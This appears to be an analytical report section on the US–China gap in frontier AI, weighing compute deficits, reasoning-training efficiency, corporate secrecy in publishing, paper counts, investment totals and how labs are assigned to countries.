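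A sudden cut in compute is close to a natural experiment, and it could show the effect of chips much more clearly than a comparison of two countries. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training on another model's answers, at around the same time. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed those defences for the delay and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two measures caused it.

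### How long a lag should a compute deficit cause?

A compute ratio says nothing directly about months, but a simple model can convert one into the other. Call a developer's compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency (how much capability it gets from each operation) its effective compute. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g every year in both countries, and that American developers always have R times as much as Chinese ones. Chinese developers then reach today's American level once their own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that takes L years, g^L = R, and taking logarithms gives

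lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g).

If R = 5, as in the supercomputer data, and g = 12, as it would be if compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the lag is 1.61 / 2.48 = 0.65 years, or about 8 months. This is close to the measured average of seven months.

The match is weaker with other reasonable inputs. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

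Efficiency is harder to estimate, but comparing two models gives a rough minimum. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored more than 13 points higher on the ECI with an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth as much. So the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least fivefold in 22 months, or by a factor of 2.4 a year. Multiplying this by the two growth rates for compute gives g = 8 and g = 6. Both are probably too low, because R1 did much better than GPT-4.

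| Lag in months | R = 5 | R = 7 | R = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 12 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| g = 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| g = 6 | 11 | 13 | 18 |

Every entry is longer than the measured lag of seven months. The compute deficit is therefore more than enough to explain China's lag, which raises the question of why the lag isn't longer. Part of the answer may be that R is too high. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a national total is a poor guide to how much goes into research and training. Chinese developers may also have caught up on efficiency by learning from American models and papers, or they may have been more efficient to begin with, which would leave some room for China's research strength to matter.

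Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even large changes in compute shift it only modestly. With g = 8, doubling R adds four months. If China had no smuggled chips and so lost a third of its compute, the lag would grow by a little over two months. Export controls could therefore be working as intended and still have an effect that is hard to see in three years of data.

The formula also assumes that R stays the same, but the American share of new compute has been rising, so the predicted lag should be getting longer.

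### DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3

Comparisons between individual models fit the compute explanation less well. The next table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates, which run to the end of 2025, and the ECI scores it published in September 2026. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of about 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
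|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 | confident | 139.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 | likely | 146.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 4.9 | confident | 140.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 15 | speculative | 143.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | 21 | likely | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | February 2025 | 33 | likely | 141.8 |
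| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 66 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, US | February 2025 | 350 | likely | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 500 | speculative | 146.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 are effectively tied on the index, at 139.7 and 139.1, though DeepSeek used about a ninetieth of xAI's compute. With R = 88 and g = 12, the formula predicts that DeepSeek would need 22 months after Grok 3's release to match it, but DeepSeek released R1 four weeks before Grok 3.

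Errors in the estimates can't explain this. Even if DeepSeek used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and xAI used only a tenth of the amount estimated for it, xAI would still have used about three times as much as DeepSeek for the same score.

A better explanation is that xAI got unusually little from its compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, scored almost three points higher with about a tenth of the training compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by three points with about an eighth of the compute. So the ninetyfold ratio breaks down into a factor of nearly 11 between xAI and Anthropic, both American companies, and a factor of about 8 between Anthropic and DeepSeek. The second factor is close to the national ratio, but the formula turns it into a lag of about 10 months, while a two-point deficit amounts to less than two months at the frontier's pace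 since late 2024.

Reasoning training accounts for much of what remains. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December 2024, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The model gradually learns to write out long solutions, check its work and try a different approach when one fails.

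The gain was large and took little extra training compute. V3 scored 133.1 and R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, so DeepSeek gained 6.6 points for about 18% more training compute. Epoch AI found that the frontier among models without reasoning training rose by only 6 points a year. These figures don't include the compute used to answer questions, though, and a reasoning model uses far more of it per answer.

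Grok 3 had no such advantage, because Epoch AI tested the version that xAI sold to developers, which answered without reasoning at length. xAI's smaller Grok-3 mini, which did reason, scored 141.0. Comparing Grok 3 with the original V3 instead gives the American model a six-point lead rather than a tie. But DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version, which was also not a reasoning model, came within two points of Grok 3. Differences in reasoning training therefore explain only part of the result.

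### What happens once everyone has the method

The main defence of the compute explanation is that a new method gives only a temporary advantage. Under the formula, the outcome depends on the ratio of effective compute, which is the compute ratio multiplied by the efficiency ratio. A developer that adopts a better method early can offset a shortage of chips. Once its rivals have the method too, the efficiency ratio moves back towards 1 and the outcome again depends on the compute ratio.

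Reasoning training spread within months. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. The method also benefits from more compute, since each training step requires the model to generate many attempts. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more training and more thinking time.

xAI's results fit the reply well. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points more than Grok 3 for an estimated 43% more training compute, a gain similar to DeepSeek's, and since xAI had started from a stronger base it finished about seven points above R1. OpenAI moved even faster. Its best model led R1 by three points in January 2025, and by April its new model, o3, led by more than seven.

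Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit this explanation well. Moonshot released it in November 2025, well after the leading American companies had adopted reasoning training, and it scored within a point of Grok 4 with what may have been less than 1% of the compute. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative and xAI is a poor benchmark, but Kimi K2 Thinking also scored only four points below GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and used about sixteen times as much compute. Chinese developers evidently kept finding or borrowing efficiency improvements after the first advantage had gone.

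A month after Kimi K2 Thinking was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored nine points higher. A lead of that size would be expected if access to compute explains the mismatch, but Epoch AI has no training-compute estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro or its closest rivals from Google and Anthropic. The public data therefore can't show whether American companies regained their lead through more compute or better unpublished methods.

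## How much of the mismatch comes from research that companies do not publish?

Better unpublished methods could explain both the mismatch and the American lead. On this view, the research that matters most for frontier models happens inside companies, which either keep it secret or post it in places that bibliographic databases don't index. Most of the leading companies are American, so a paper count would miss more American than Chinese research.

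Companies might be withholding a few decisive results, or so many papers that the United States only appears to do less research than China. There is fairly good evidence that they withhold important results, but they would have to withhold an implausibly large number of papers to explain the gap in volume.

### Companies build the models and universities write the papers

Stanford HAI credits companies alone with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one by themselves and five together with companies. But companies wrote only 11.5% of the AI papers of 2024, against 68.1% for universities and 12.4% for government institutions. (These shares leave out papers with no known institution.)

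Some mismatch would exist even if companies published all their research. Academic careers depend on publications, and a company can build an excellent model largely from methods others have published.

The most-cited papers are more suggestive of secrecy. Companies had 17 of the year's 100 most-cited papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. But Stanford HAI puts joint papers by companies and universities in a separate category, so the fall could reflect more joint research as well as more secrecy. Google alone contributed to seven papers on the 2024 list, more than the whole industry category, so company researchers still contribute to widely cited work.

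Developers release training code less often than papers. Of the 95 notable models, 80 came without their training code, and only four came with open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models came with open-source training code as came without any. Since at most 15 of the 95 came with any training code, at least half of China's 30 models came without it, even though Chinese developers are known for open-weight models. Anyone can run and adapt an open-weight model, but they can't see how the developer made it.

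### How frontier labs came to disclose less

OpenAI has published less technical detail about its newer models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models, notes that GPT-3 came with a large research paper. The GPT-4 report left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series, readers have to piece the information together from launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and risks).

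Paper counts barely change when companies withhold research details. The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one publication, although a rival could learn far more about training from the GPT-3 paper. Launch posts may not be counted, but there are too few to affect national totals much. Counting ten more documents for each of the 19 notable models that OpenAI released in 2025 would add only 190 publications to the American total.

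Google DeepMind restricted publication more directly. In April 2025, The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers related to generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to Google's 2017 research. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

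Both accounts can be true. A six-month embargo delays a paper without removing it, so the annual count hardly changes. But the delay is nearly as long as the average Chinese lag of seven months, and Google may already have trained a model with the new method by the time a paper appears. The embargo also applies to the papers that matter most for frontier models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from companies that joined the index that year, such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies in both editions, Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

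### What happens when researchers join companies

Studies that follow individual researchers give a better idea of how much goes unpublished, because they compare the same people before and after a move.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Pay helps explain the move. After inflation, the top 1% of industry researchers earned about $1.9 million a year in 2021, more than three times as much as in 2001, while the top 1% in academia earned about $390,000.

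Akcigit and colleagues studied how leaving academia affects output by comparing researchers who left with researchers who changed universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed in their jobs. Three years later, those who had left academia were writing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents, relative to those who had changed universities.

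Some of the research that companies don't publish in papers appears in patents, which are public. But counting patents wouldn't put the United States ahead. Stanford HAI finds that China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide and compared those who joined one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) with those who took tenure-track university jobs. After five years, the company recruits' output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the academics', and their output of other computer science papers by about 65%. The true effect could be smaller if researchers publish unusually heavily just before a move to attract an offer, or larger if their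 output was already set to rise.

The researchers who leave universities for companies are often the strongest. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), measured this growing flow. A later study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to go. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports, apparently from the same study, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

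The studies have conflicting findings on what happens to the quality of the published work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of innovation research, reports that the 2025 study covered 143,000 researchers and found that their work becomes less cited and less novel as they spend more time in industry. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that recruits to the six companies became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any cited work, but more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. Companies may let their researchers publish less often while still approving some of the best work.

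That last result counts against a strong version of the secrecy claim. If the big companies had been hiding their best AI research, their recruits should have produced fewer highly cited AI papers. But the data end in 2023, before the reported restrictions at Google DeepMind, and don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How many papers would have to be missing?

Applying Stanford HAI's national shares to the 258,000 AI papers of 2024 gives about 45,800 Chinese papers and 18,800 American ones. The United States would need another 27,000 to match China.

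Companies wrote about 24.5% of the American papers, or 4,600. They would have to withhold almost six papers for every one they publish to account for the whole gap of 27,000 papers between the United States and China. Companies wrote 18% of the Chinese papers, or about 8,200, so Chinese companies publish more AI papers than American ones. Even if American companies published as many, the gap would still be 23,400 papers, because most of it comes from universities, government institutions and nonprofits.

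The studies of researchers who changed jobs allow some rough estimates of what American companies might be holding back.

| Assumption | Extra papers a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits to six big companies had chosen academic jobs instead (Miserocchi and colleagues) | 1,050 | 4% |
| Authors of US company papers would otherwise have published at the rate implied by a 65% drop (Akcigit and colleagues) | 8,500 | 32% |
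| All US industry researchers published as often as academics (from the same study's figures for 2019) | 21,000 | 78% |

The lowest figure is Miserocchi and colleagues' own rough calculation. It covers recruits in all countries but only AI conference papers. These make up about 24% of AI publications, so scaling the figure up to include journals and preprints would give about 4,400, or 16% of the gap.

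For the middle figure, suppose that the 4,600 company papers are the 35% that remains after a 65% drop. Without that drop, there would have been about 13,100, so about 8,500 are missing. This estimate is probably too high, since many company researchers never held an academic job.

The highest figure assumes that all American AI researchers would publish at the rate of those at universities. In 2019, university researchers made up 32% of the total and wrote 68% of the papers. If everyone had published at their rate, there would have been about 2.1 times as many papers (0.68/0.32). Applying that multiple to 2024 gives the United States about 40,000 papers, still fewer than China. The two countries would be level if industry's share of researchers had since reached 72% with its share of papers unchanged. The 40,000 figure is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, because many industry researchers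 spend their time building products rather than doing research that their companies keep unpublished.

These estimates also assume that Chinese companies withhold no research. If their researchers' published output had fallen by the same 65%, another 15,300 Chinese papers would be missing, and the gap would grow to about 34,000. Counting unpublished research would shrink the gap only if withholding were much more common in the United States than in China, and none of these studies measures how common it is in China.

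### Papers with no known country

The gap is the weakest part of this calculation because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to about 101,000 of the 2024 papers, nearly four times the gap. Hung suggests that the American share of papers may have declined partly because research moved to company labs, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If records from those labs also tend to lack an address, the American total could be much too low.

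China leads the United States by 17 percentage points among papers with a known country. To draw level overall, the United States would need a lead of about 27 points among the papers without one. American companies could hardly cause such a reversal alone, since companies worldwide wrote only about 18,000 of the papers with a known institution.

If the unassigned papers divide in the same way as the others, the gap is about 44,000 rather than 27,000. Stanford HAI also counts only papers in English, and including Chinese-language papers would widen the gap further. The missing data make the size of the gap very uncertain, but they give little reason to think it disappears.

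### Do secret methods give American models an advantage?

A few results can matter more than thousands of papers, so the volume calculation can't show that secrecy is unimportant. Outsiders can't count secret methods, but they should be able to see the effects. If American companies had much better methods, their models should get more capability from the same compute than Chinese models do.

The estimates for 2025 show no such advantage, since Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5, apparently with far less training compute. China's chip shortage is more than enough to explain its lag, and a large American advantage in secret methods should have made that lag longer than it is.

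Secret methods can also leak or be rediscovered. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1-preview to reason, but DeepSeek published a working method four months later. Four months is a useful head start, so secrecy may explain some of the American lead at any given moment. It doesn't explain as well why that lead has lasted for years, unless the companies keep finding new methods as quickly as the old ones spread.

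### Publishing and closing in China

Chinese developers had a reputation for openness in 2025 because they released detailed methods alongside their models. DeepSeek published its paper on R1 in January, and Alibaba published a technical report on Qwen3 in May. By broader measures, both companies disclosed rather little. Together with Meta, they averaged 30 out of 100 on Wan and colleagues' disclosure index, below the overall average. The index also covers training data, usage policies and the effects of models on society, so a company can explain an algorithm thoroughly and still score badly.

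DeepSeek has since disclosed less about pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 requirements about data, compute and methods. The first three DeepSeek entries each met six. DeepSeek-V3 met five, V3.2 met four and V4-Flash, from 2026, met three. Alibaba's Qwen series fell from five to three, then returned to five with Qwen3.

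DeepSeek's score fell by three checklist items, which doesn't prove that the company deliberately withheld anything. Islam and Zaman give no credit for an earlier disclosure unless the new report says that it still applies. They also exclude reinforcement learning and other later training, where R1 made its main contribution. Still, Chinese reports never included enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the models, and DeepSeek's appear to be getting less detailed.

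Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing its models' weights. In August 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the company would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, within about a week. Days later, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model. In November, the company launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters, so size doesn't explain the change. Alibaba may have decided that its best model was worth more as a paid service.

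A company can explain how it trained a model without releasing the weights, or release the weights with a report that leaves out most of the training. Researchers in other countries could lose more from less detailed reports than from closed weights, because they can use a published method to improve models they have yet to build.

### What a paper count captures as companies close

When companies publish less, a paper count mainly loses corporate research, so it reflects university and government research more. If a country does an amount of research R and publishes a share s of it, its paper count is P = sR. A fall in P alone therefore doesn't show whether the country is doing less research or publishing a smaller share of it. If China and the United States did equal amounts of research, the 2024 totals would imply that the United States published about 41% as large a share of its research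 as China did.

Unpublished research also affects the test of whether papers help to predict capability once compute is known. If the countries with the best models publish the smallest share of their research, P will understate research most where capability is highest. The estimated effect of papers, b, will then be too low, so a value near zero wouldn't show that research is useless for building models.

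Company secrecy affects lists of highly cited papers more than total counts, because companies write a larger share of the best-known work in some years and each list has only 100 places. It hardly changes the totals. If every Chinese company stopped publishing, China would lose about 8,200 papers a year and still have twice as many as the United States, but developers elsewhere would lose access to some of the most useful research on building frontier models.

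## Why do a few companies matter more than a country's research total?

A country's paper count is a sum over thousands of institutions, while its capability at the frontier depends only on its best lab. If p₁, p₂, … are the papers from each institution, and c₁, c₂, … are the capabilities of each lab's best model, then

P = p₁ + p₂ + … and C = max(c₁, c₂, …).

Another average university department raises P and leaves C where it was.

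Suppose country A has 1,000 units of resources (researchers, chips and money) spread evenly over 100 teams, and country B has 400 units spread evenly over four. If each unit produces one paper a year, A publishes 2.5 times as much as B, which is roughly China's lead over the United States in Stanford HAI's data. But each team in A has only 10 units to build a model with, while each team in B has 100.

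This example assumes that all teams are equally good. In practice some teams get much more from the same resources, and A is more likely to have an exceptional team because it has 100 teams to B's four. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 100 teams will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the typical team, and the best of four about 1.0. To make up for a tenfold shortage of resources, A's best team must be ten times as efficient as B's. With a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation must therefore multiply efficiency by about 4.7. That would mean about one team in six gets at least 4.7 times as much from its resources as a typical team.

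Differences that large do occur. In February 2025, Anthropic released a better model than xAI did, using about a tenth of the training compute. But skill only helps a team that has the resources for a serious attempt. If a frontier model takes at least 50 units, none of A's teams can build one, however skilled they are.

### Which companies built the models of 2025

The next table shows how many notable models Stanford HAI credits to each of seven companies in 2025, along with the ECI score of each company's best model that year. The scores come from a version of Epoch AI's index that covers models up to December 2025, and they differ by a point or two from the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

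| Company | Country | Notable models, 2025 | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 19 | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Google | United States | 12 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| Alibaba | China | 11 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | 7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 |
| xAI | United States | 5 | Grok 4 | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 |
| Moonshot | China | 3 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 |

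The four American companies in the table built 43 notable models, 86% of the American total of 50. China's output was less concentrated, but its four most productive companies built about 70% of its 30. A count of notable models is also a total, and a company can build many without building the best. Alibaba built more than Anthropic, but its best model scored almost five points lower than Anthropic's.

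Universities built only one notable model by themselves. Tsinghua University in Beijing is credited with four, but Epoch AI lists at least two strong Chinese models of 2025, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, jointly under Tsinghua and the company Z.ai. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have about 25 notable models each since 2014, compared with Google's 191, and neither university appears on Stanford HAI's chart for 2025.

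### What a frontier lab has that a university lacks

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train its model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Epoch AI, about 2,000 times as many as a university group with eight. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Stanford HAI found that some training runs last more than 100 days. A lab therefore needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months, and others who collect the text, filter it and remove duplicates.

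Some university researchers could do these jobs, but a university has little reason to put dozens of them on one project for years. Doctoral students need results of their own, and a well-run data pipeline is hard to turn into a thesis. A frontier lab also has to repeat the process, since developers learn from each large run what to change in the next. Moonshot, for example, has been releasing a major model about every six months.

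All this costs far more than research grants can cover. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, about half of it on research and development and half on serving users. It also reports that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, so OpenAI's compute spending in one year was about four-fifths of the government's total over twelve years.

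Users help pay that bill. By early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Users also show a lab which requests its models handle badly and which answers people prefer, and the lab can use this in training. A university group that releases a model usually gets little revenue or feedback from users.

Good research can still replace some of this scale. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the American nonprofit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful pruning and curation of the training data. But matching a large model on several benchmarks is much easier than matching it on most, and Ai2 has only one model on the 2025 list.

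### How much more do American companies spend?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. In generative AI, the category closest to frontier models, American companies received about 110 times as much as Chinese ones. A few companies received much of this money. Only 28 of the world's 5,505 private AI investments in 2025 exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September were each larger than China's total for the year.

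These figures cover venture capital and similar private deals, but not what a company such as Alibaba spends from its own profits, what labs raise on the stock market, or government funds. These omissions can be misleading. South Korea's AI companies attracted $1.8 billion in private investment, less than a third of the British figure, but the country built more notable models than the United Kingdom. Most came from LG, an established conglomerate that can pay for its own lab.

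Chinese technology companies' own spending is several times larger than private investment in Chinese AI. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the leading companies' capital spending was about $65 billion in 2025. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites a forecast of 490 billion yuan (about $69 billion) for AI investment, including spending by the big telecoms operators. The American technology giants spent six times as much as the Chinese ones in 2025, according to figures from the state-backed Chinese investment bank CICC in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

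The ratio is about the same for 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will double to $139 billion, against about $800 billion in the United States.

State money is harder to measure. In China, much of it passes through government guidance funds, which invest public money to make a profit and to serve industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The last row of the next table adds this $184 billion to China's private investment since 2013, and the $20.4 billion of American contracts and grants to the American figure.

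| What the figure covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 forecast (Rhodium Group) | about $800bn | $139bn | 6 |
| Private and state outlays "in recent years" (CICC) | $563bn | $165bn | 3.4 |
| Private investment since 2013 plus state funding | $778bn | $316bn | 2.5 |

The last row is rough because the periods don't match and some state money may already be in the private figures, since guidance funds often invest alongside private firms. Forecasts of current state spending are also hard to reconcile. Tech Wire Asia reported a Bank of America forecast that the Chinese government would contribute up to $56 billion in 2025 and the internet companies only $24 billion, far below Moody's figure for the companies. The bank forecast total Chinese AI capital spending of $98 billion that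 year, about a fifth of the annual American spending that the consultancy Bain expected, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. A ratio between about 3 and 6 seems much more realistic than 23.

Even so, the broader totals probably overstate what Chinese frontier labs can use. Rhodium Group expects state investment to remain focused on chips rather than labs. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a national fund puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible results before they move. They also often require companies to invest in the local economy. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a deadline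 for going public.

Such a system suits many start-ups with products nearly ready to sell, but it is less suited to a lab that needs billions of dollars for a model that may fail. It tends to make China look like country A in the example.

There are exceptions. Powerful state-backed institutions joined a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The round was larger than all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025, but slightly smaller than OpenAI's spending on compute that year.

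DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but he has evidently changed his mind. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Stan also reports Rhodium Group's estimate that China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined. Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, expects a lack of finance to matter more than chip controls in the long run.

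However, money and chips are hard to separate. Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group, so the chip shortage explains part of the spending gap. Adding money to the capability equation is therefore less useful, because K already includes much of the same information.

Spending the most does not guarantee the best model either. Meta expects capital spending of $130–145 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global, about as much as Rhodium Group forecasts for China's major technology and telecoms companies combined. Not all of that money goes on training, but Meta is no longer among the usual contenders for the best model. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

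### Which country does a lab belong to?

When one lab can decide a country's score, the rule for assigning labs to countries matters a lot. The most important case is Google DeepMind, which began in London, was bought by Google in 2014, and now has staff in both the UK and the US. Epoch AI lists the Gemini models under both countries, although it has a "Multinational" label for organisations with ties to several countries.

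A model's country label matters even more in a ranking by best model than in a count of notable models. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in the table above, so counting it as British would put the United Kingdom, with less than 3% of the world's papers, level with or ahead of the United States.

Whether to count DeepMind as American or British should depend on what the ranking is for. DeepMind is American in a ranking of who controls the model and the chips it runs on, because Google owns both. If the ranking is about where the expertise is, a good part of DeepMind's is British. Paper counts follow the expertise, since a paper from DeepMind's London office normally adds to the British total. DeepMind can therefore raise Britain's paper count while adding to American capability.

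American labs also employ many researchers who grew up and studied abroad, and the countries that educated them get no credit for the models. Migration data give some idea of how long this can continue. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year.

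Those two figures imply that the inflow had fallen by only about 45% before the last year. Incomplete recent data may explain part of the last year's sudden drop. If the drop is real, it should affect the next decade's labs more than today's, which already have their staff.

Capital used to cross borders as well. Wang notes that foreign firms such as Goldman Sachs helped fund Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu early on. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, but only about 20% by 2023. Chinese labs have come to rely more on domestic funding, while American labs still recruit staff from around the world.

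### The case for many good labs

Gul thinks China is distinctive because dozens of its companies can build competitive models, which people miss when they look for a single leader. He says these companies come from unlikely places. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached the top three on OpenRouter in June 2026, the month it released LongCat 2.0.

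Gul sees two advantages in this. One or two Chinese companies can fail without taking the country out of the race, and its companies can lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video with its Seedance model. The second point is a fair objection to any ranking by one best model, because the ECI doesn't measure video generation. A country could lead in several fields without ranking first on a general index.

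For China, the ECI scores support the claim about failure. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 0.7 points of one another at the end of 2025, so losing any one of them would barely have lowered China's best score. The United States wasn't relying on one company either. Without Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, its best model would have been Grok 4, which still scored two points more than Alibaba's best. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it suggests that the United States could have kept its lead after losing any single lab, and perhaps after losing all three.

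Having many labs could also raise the level of the best one. Gul names 15 Chinese developers. If they had equal resources, merging them into three would give each lab five times as much, but the most skilled of three labs is on average 0.9 standard deviations less skilled than the most skilled of 15. Merging would therefore produce a better top lab unless one standard deviation of skill were worth more than about a sixfold increase in resources.

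That is hard to achieve, but perhaps not impossible given how differently xAI and Anthropic performed. China also loses less from splitting its resources than this calculation implies, because its labs have published many of their methods and model weights, so a small lab doesn't need to rediscover what others have released.

China has already tried something close to the extreme version. After ChatGPT came out, so many companies built language models that Chinese commentators called it the Hundred Model War. Wang counts at least 130 of these models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total, and describes many as nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this competition "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Many data centres built during the boom stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity.

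Wang nevertheless thinks the competition did China some good. It cut the price of using models by more than 90%, and survivors such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba now find customers abroad. She compares it with electric cars, where about 500 Chinese ventures started between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed. One of the survivors, BYD, overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. On this view, having many companies helps identify the few that deserve more resources, but it benefits the frontier only once those few get them.

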